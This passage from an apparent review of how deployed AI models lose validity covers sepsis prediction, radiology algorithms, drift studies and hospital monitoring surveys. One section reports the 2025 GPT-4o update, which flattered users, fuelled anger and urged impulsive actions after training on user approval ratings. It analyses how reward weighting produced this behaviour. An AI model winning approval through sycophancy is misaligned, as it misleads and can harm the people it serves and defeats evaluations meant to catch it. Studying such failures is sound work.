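Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses an ensemble of decision trees and can be trained on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original. The study compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC fell by only about 0.02 when the study excluded predictions made after doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it depends much less on doctors' orders than the old one did.

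The sepsis alert still raises many false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts.

The alerts may also have created a feedback loop. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and the new version's alerts were live, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help create the label that made it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely to have had much effect, because the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version replaced the old. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version had been sending alerts too, and any effect the two shared would already have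 been present in the earlier rate.

In a silent test, doctors don't see a model's scores, so the scores can't influence the labels. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent test of a locally trained copy of the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89, with no detectable drift over five and a half months, so the new version can do well without this feedback. The same scores had an AUC of 0.94 under the definition of sepsis used in American hospitals' quality reports and 0.85 under one designed for public-health surveillance. Performance was weaker before the first lactate order, with an AUC of 0.75.

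The least favourable result comes from a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the general version, without local training, silently at three hospitals. Its AUC was 0.86 when they scored each patient by the highest prediction, but 0.62 when they checked repeatedly during the stay whether the latest predictions anticipated sepsis within eight hours. By the second measure, it produced 24 false alerts for every true one.

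Dutta and colleagues also tested individual predictions over eight hours and obtained an AUC of 0.84. Local training may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Most of their sepsis cases began within 12 hours, so a model can raise its pooled AUC just by giving higher scores early in the stay. The hourly analysis removes that advantage.

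### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update intended to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

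OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, which cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

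A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favors. To use invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering answer 6 points higher. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by the same amount.

OpenAI's checks before release included automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The trial users seemed to like the model, but this was weak evidence. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used to train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to pass.

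Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, which was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the flattery was already a big news story, as the programmer Willison (2025) observed, so it is hard to know how quickly OpenAI would have acted on its internal data alone.

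The cause of the failure is less certain than the failure itself. OpenAI first attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then to several changes, in a longer account published on 2 May. Neither account includes measurements that separate the effects of these changes, and outsiders cannot repeat the training. OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. It published no measurements of the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether the update changed how the model represented a good answer or only which answers it gave.

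### Routes to failure and feedback loops

Of the five routes to failure, Google Flu Trends and the first sepsis model both failed through the one in which a correlate stops being a reliable sign of its referent. Searches became a less reliable sign of flu over time, whereas doctors' orders had never been a sign of sepsis that doctors did not yet suspect. Neither model had been updated when it failed, so both were brittle. GPT-4o failed through the feedback route, and its weights did change.

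| | Google Flu Trends | First sepsis model | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to track | Doctor visits for flu-like illness | Sepsis before it sets in | The quality of an answer |
| Relied on | Searches that accompany flu | Doctors' orders, in part | Users' approval, in part |
| Who could see the failure | Anyone with CDC reports | Researchers with timed hospital records | Users |
| Feedback loop | Inferred, and through the search engine | Not shown | Exists, but its effect is inferred |

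Only the GPT-4o case has a documented feedback loop, since OpenAI states that it trained the model on ratings of ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI judged that this loop caused the flattery. The controlled work on user feedback makes this plausible because it shows that training on approval can produce such behaviour, but it used other models and simulated users. OpenAI could test its judgement directly by training the same update without the ratings. Google could have run a similar test by turning off search suggestions for a random group of users and checking whether their searches matched the CDC's figures better.

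Case reports are most useful for revealing failures that nobody was testing for. Kamran and colleagues report that researchers had not previously measured how well sepsis models predict before treatment begins. Dutta and colleagues, and Wong, Currey and colleagues, have since tested the revised model this way. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before April 2025 but began adding tests for it to the release process only after the rollback.

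These case reports cannot show how common such failures are. All three systems were famous or widely used, and all three failed in ways that someone outside the company could see. The same faults in a bank's fraud detector might never become public. If 1,000 systems are in use, three published failures could mean that only three have failed, or that 300 have failed and 1% of the failures became public. Finding out which is true would require testing every system on a list drawn up without regard to how well the systems worked.

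## Reviews, surveys and the question of how often

Nobody appears to have tested deployed AI systems from a list of that kind, so there is no reliable figure for the share that lose validity in a given year. Researchers have answered narrower questions, such as how many radiology algorithms score lower at a second hospital and how many American hospitals check their models after launch. Nearly all of these counts come from medicine.

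### What a frequency would need

A usable figure would look like this invented one: 12% of the sepsis models in use in American hospitals on 1 January 2025 were missing at least 10 more cases in every 100 by the end of the year. It includes the event (missing more cases), the systems at risk, the period, and a threshold beyond which patients would probably suffer.

The same systems can look reliable or unreliable depending on the period over which failures are counted. If 10% of the systems still working fail each year, 41% will have failed after five years. The definition of failure matters just as much. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks in use and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period. The best and worst quarters differ by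 0.08, but no quarter differs from the average by more than about 0.04. If a difference of 0.05 counts as failure, the model fails when its best quarter is compared with its worst but passes when each quarter is compared with the average.

No published figure for deployed AI in general appears to meet all four conditions. *Emerging algorithmic bias* comes closest, but only for three models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. It followed them from 2014 to 2023, using a monitoring procedure that recalibrated a model when its calibration across all patients slipped. All three drifted and were recalibrated 2, 6 and 4 times respectively. That is 12 recalibrations in 30 model-years, or an average of one every two and a half years per model.

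The average is misleading, however, because eight of the 12 recalibrations fell in 2014, the first year of the test, and 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Changes in calibration also triggered the recalibrations, with no stated link to harm. Nor does the count reflect all of the damage, since recalibration did not restore the accuracy of the models for death and pneumonia.

### Accuracy at a new hospital

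The best-defined counts come from comparing an algorithm's score on data from its original source with its score on data from elsewhere. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) collected 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that made this comparison for algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. The share of the 86 algorithms that declined depends on how large a drop is counted. On the outside data, 70 (81%) scored lower, 42 (49%) by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 21 (24%) by at least 0.10.

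Chance alone would produce some of these declines. If changing hospitals made no difference, about half the algorithms would still score lower on the outside data, so the baseline for the 81% is 50%, not zero. Small outside tests can also produce larger declines by chance. An algorithm with a true AUC of 0.90, tested on 50 patients with a disease and 50 without it, will score 0.85 or less about 6% of the time. Developers also tend to publish the version that did best on their own data, and its score was probably due in part to luck. Even so, chance could hardly explain 70 declines out of 86.

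Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the fall in performance. A hospital reading a published evaluation would therefore have trouble predicting whether the algorithm was among the quarter with the largest falls.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, compared internal and external performance in the 77 studies that allowed it. Performance fell by 6% on average outside the original institution, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 17 studies (22%) reported a drop of more than 10%. That share is close to the 24% that Yu and colleagues found at a similar threshold, but the two reviews are probably not independent, because 84 of the 109 externally validated studies in *Radiology artificial intelligence* date from 2018 and 2019, within the period that Yu and colleagues searched. Only 31% of the studies in the review used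 external validation, so it is unknown how the other algorithms would have performed at outside institutions.

More recent reviews cover single diseases and show how much the results vary. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model that was more accurate at a hospital in Jammu (98.2%) than on its original data (96.4%), and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers left out of its training. Another model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.3%, which means its error rate rose nearly eightfold, from 0.6% to 4.7%.

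An average can also hide how uncertain the result is for the next model. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, the nine studies with independent external tests had a pooled sensitivity of 0.90, close to the 0.92 for the 20 studies without them. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99, so a new model might detect anywhere from about a third of lupus cases to nearly all of them. The two groups also contain different models, so the gap of 0.02 does not measure how much any one model's sensitivity fell.

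### Decline over time

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, looked for clinical studies that had tried to keep a model accurate as the data changed over time. Of 4,457 candidate publications, 15 qualified. All 11 that measured calibration found that it worsened. Only 3 of the 12 that measured discrimination (how well a model ranks patients) found a decline.

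Neither result is a failure rate, because the review included only studies that applied a remedy for drift, and few researchers would publish a remedy for a model that had not declined. The three studies with worse discrimination all used data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and two of them dealt with a change in its record-keeping system. The 25% figure therefore reflects one hospital's experience more than a general rate. The 15 studies also had no common threshold for how large a change counts as deterioration.

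*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) brings together 25 reviews of clinical AI after development, found through searches up to February 2026. One, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, covered 75 silent trials. Performance often fell when models moved from stored records to live data, but El Arab and colleagues give no figure for how often. Another review, by Silva and colleagues, dealt with change over time, and none of its studies had evaluated a model in active clinical use.

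El Arab and colleagues caution that their findings are not estimates of how common any practice or problem is. Several of the 25 reviews may rest on the same studies and policy documents, and the researchers did not measure this overlap. A warning that appears in ten reviews may therefore have far fewer than ten independent sources.

The 91% from Vela and colleagues' simulations is not a general rate either, as *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) warns pathologists. The paper treats decline over time as a risk to check for, not something that happens to every model.

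### Who is looking for failures

Hospitals can count AI failures only if they monitor for them. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen and colleagues reviewed 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. According to El Arab and colleagues, only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic, and most of the rest were opinion papers, simulations and narrative accounts. Three sources dealt with monitoring for fairness between groups of patients, and one of those described a method in clinical use. A separate review of frameworks for introducing AI found that 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

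*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, about half of them specialists in clinical computing. Nearly all discussed drift or problems caused by poor data or modelling decisions. Most could describe specific failures, but people had discovered nearly all of these by chance or through an ad hoc check. One participant recalled a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The system was not an AI model, but many models would have used its results as inputs.

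One specialist said that his organisation's predictions always drift, for example between Mondays and Fridays. This change in outputs may be correct if the patients or the workload also differ between those days. Survey answers about whether practitioners had "seen drift" would therefore mix harmless changes with losses of validity. Owens and colleagues also recruited people through personal contacts and recommendations, so we can use their interviews to explain why failures go unnoticed, but not to estimate how often they happen.

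Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres that build their own models. Part of their explanation is that hospitals have reasons not to look for problems. A hospital is not always liable for harm it never knew about, and several participants described a fear of falling behind institutions that adopt AI faster.

Surveys of American hospitals are more favourable. A brief from ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their records systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of those users monitored models after introducing them. But *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) puts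 the share at 58.1% for the same year, using the association's survey.

The two figures most likely differ because the higher one counts hospitals that monitor any of their models, while the lower one counts only those that monitor all or most of them. ASTP reports that fewer hospitals meet the stricter standard. Huang and colleagues also reweighted the answers because small, rural and independent hospitals had responded less often, and the reweighting probably lowered their figure further.

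Both figures come from hospitals' own reports, usually given by their chief information officer. A "yes" does not show what the hospital measured, how often, or what it found. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and these hospitals may not know whom to ask when a model's scores change. In ASTP's survey, three-quarters of hospitals also said that several entities shared responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing responsibility can bring in more expertise, but Owens and colleagues found that it often leaves no one in particular responsible for maintenance.

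### What regulators ask for and collect

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European authorities stress continued monitoring but do not specify methods for detecting a decline in performance. Part of the difficulty is that regulators wrote the rules for devices that stay the same in a fairly stable setting. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026) explains that the health data on which developers train an AI device are likely to change over time, which challenges frameworks designed for traditional devices. Without a shared method or threshold, two hospitals could carefully monitor the same model and disagree about whether it had failed.

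The data that regulators publish do not show how often models deteriorate. ASTP's brief counts the hospitals that check their models but does not report how many models failed the checks. The FDA's approval documents often lack the information needed for a baseline. El Arab and colleagues describe a review of 692 of these documents, in which 37% gave the sample size, 81.6% omitted patients' ages and 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. If a device later performs worse at a hospital with older patients, outsiders cannot tell from a document that omits ages whether the device has declined or never worked well for that group.

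### The figures side by side

The table collects the main counts of decline, including three from studies covered earlier.

| Result | Unit counted | Denominator | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81%, 49%, 24% | Algorithm scoring lower on outside data | 86 radiology algorithms | Any fall, 0.05, 0.10 | Yu and colleagues |
| 22% | Study with a lower outside score | 77 radiology studies | More than 10% | *Radiology artificial intelligence* |
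| 11 of 11 | Study with worse calibration over time | Studies of drift remedies that measured it | None agreed | Guo and colleagues |
| 3 of 12 | Study with worse discrimination over time | Studies of drift remedies that measured it | None agreed | Guo and colleagues |
| 12 | Recalibration | 3 surgical models over 10 years | Calibration alarm | *Emerging algorithmic bias* |
| 4 of 4 | Deployed system that declined | Unchanged systems in one organisation | None set | Kopanitsa |
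| 91% | Model-dataset pair that degraded | 128 simulated pairs | None stated | Vela and colleagues |
| 18 of 60 | Behaviour that shifted after supervised fine-tuning | 4 models, 15 measures each | The study's own test | Elcock and colleagues |

An average of these figures would not describe any group of systems. The mean of 81% and 3 out of 12 is 53%, but the first figure covers algorithms that changed hospital, while the second covers studies that followed models over time. Using the strictest threshold in Yu and colleagues' review would cut the mean to about 25% with the same evidence. Weighting the average would not help, because the two radiology reviews probably include some of the same algorithms, and 12 recalibrations of three models cannot be converted into a share of models that failed.

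### Why the counts may be too high or too low

Published evidence probably overstates decline in some ways. A model that stops working makes a better paper than one that keeps working. Benchmark designers also look for shifts that reduce accuracy, because a benchmark on which every model stayed accurate would be of little use. For example, if 20% of deployed models declined, and hospitals were four times as likely to publish a decline as a stable result, half of the published cases would report a decline.

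Other biases hide failures. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 deployed models decline. If hospitals monitor 58% of the models and their checks catch half of the declines among those, they will find only 58, or about 6% of the 1,000. Hospitals and vendors may then keep some of these private. A true rate of 20% could therefore appear as 50% in a literature review and as 6% or less in a register of known failures.

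The missing cases are also unlikely to be typical. Owens and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of papers on diagnostic algorithms, in which 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states did not appear. One of their participants expected that a model that a large academic centre watches closely would break unnoticed at a small community hospital in Idaho. Small, rural and independent hospitals also answer the national survey least often. If models fail more often where patients differ most from those in the training data, there is the least published evidence from the places with the highest failure rates.

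It is hard to say which biases are stronger. A hospital could avoid most of them on a small scale by listing every model it uses on a given date, setting the threshold in advance and publishing the result for each model, including those that stayed accurate.

### Counts of internal change

The reviews and surveys measure model outputs and monitoring practices, so they provide almost no evidence of how often internal representations drift. A model's lower score at a new hospital, for example, could come from either the encoder or the readout.

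Seven of the 15 studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed adjusted a model's predicted probabilities without changing the model itself, and all seven reported better calibration. A new readout could therefore correct the calibration error, although discrimination often did not change. At Beth Israel Deaconess, discrimination recovered better when clinical experts grouped the recorded measurements by underlying concept, which changed the model's inputs. This evidence is indirect and may not apply to large neural networks, because 13 of the 15 studies used logistic regression, which has no internal layers whose encoding could drift.

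For language models, the counts come from models that researchers chose to study. The 18 shifts out of 60 in Elcock and colleagues' experiment are changes in behaviour, not in representations. Tsatsos measured representations and found that probes for harmful requests kept working in all eight successor models. Even if those eight were a random sample of model updates, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%. A better estimate would require applying the same set of probes to every release from several developers over a fixed period. Outsiders could do this for models with public weights, but only the developer can read the internal activity of a closed model.
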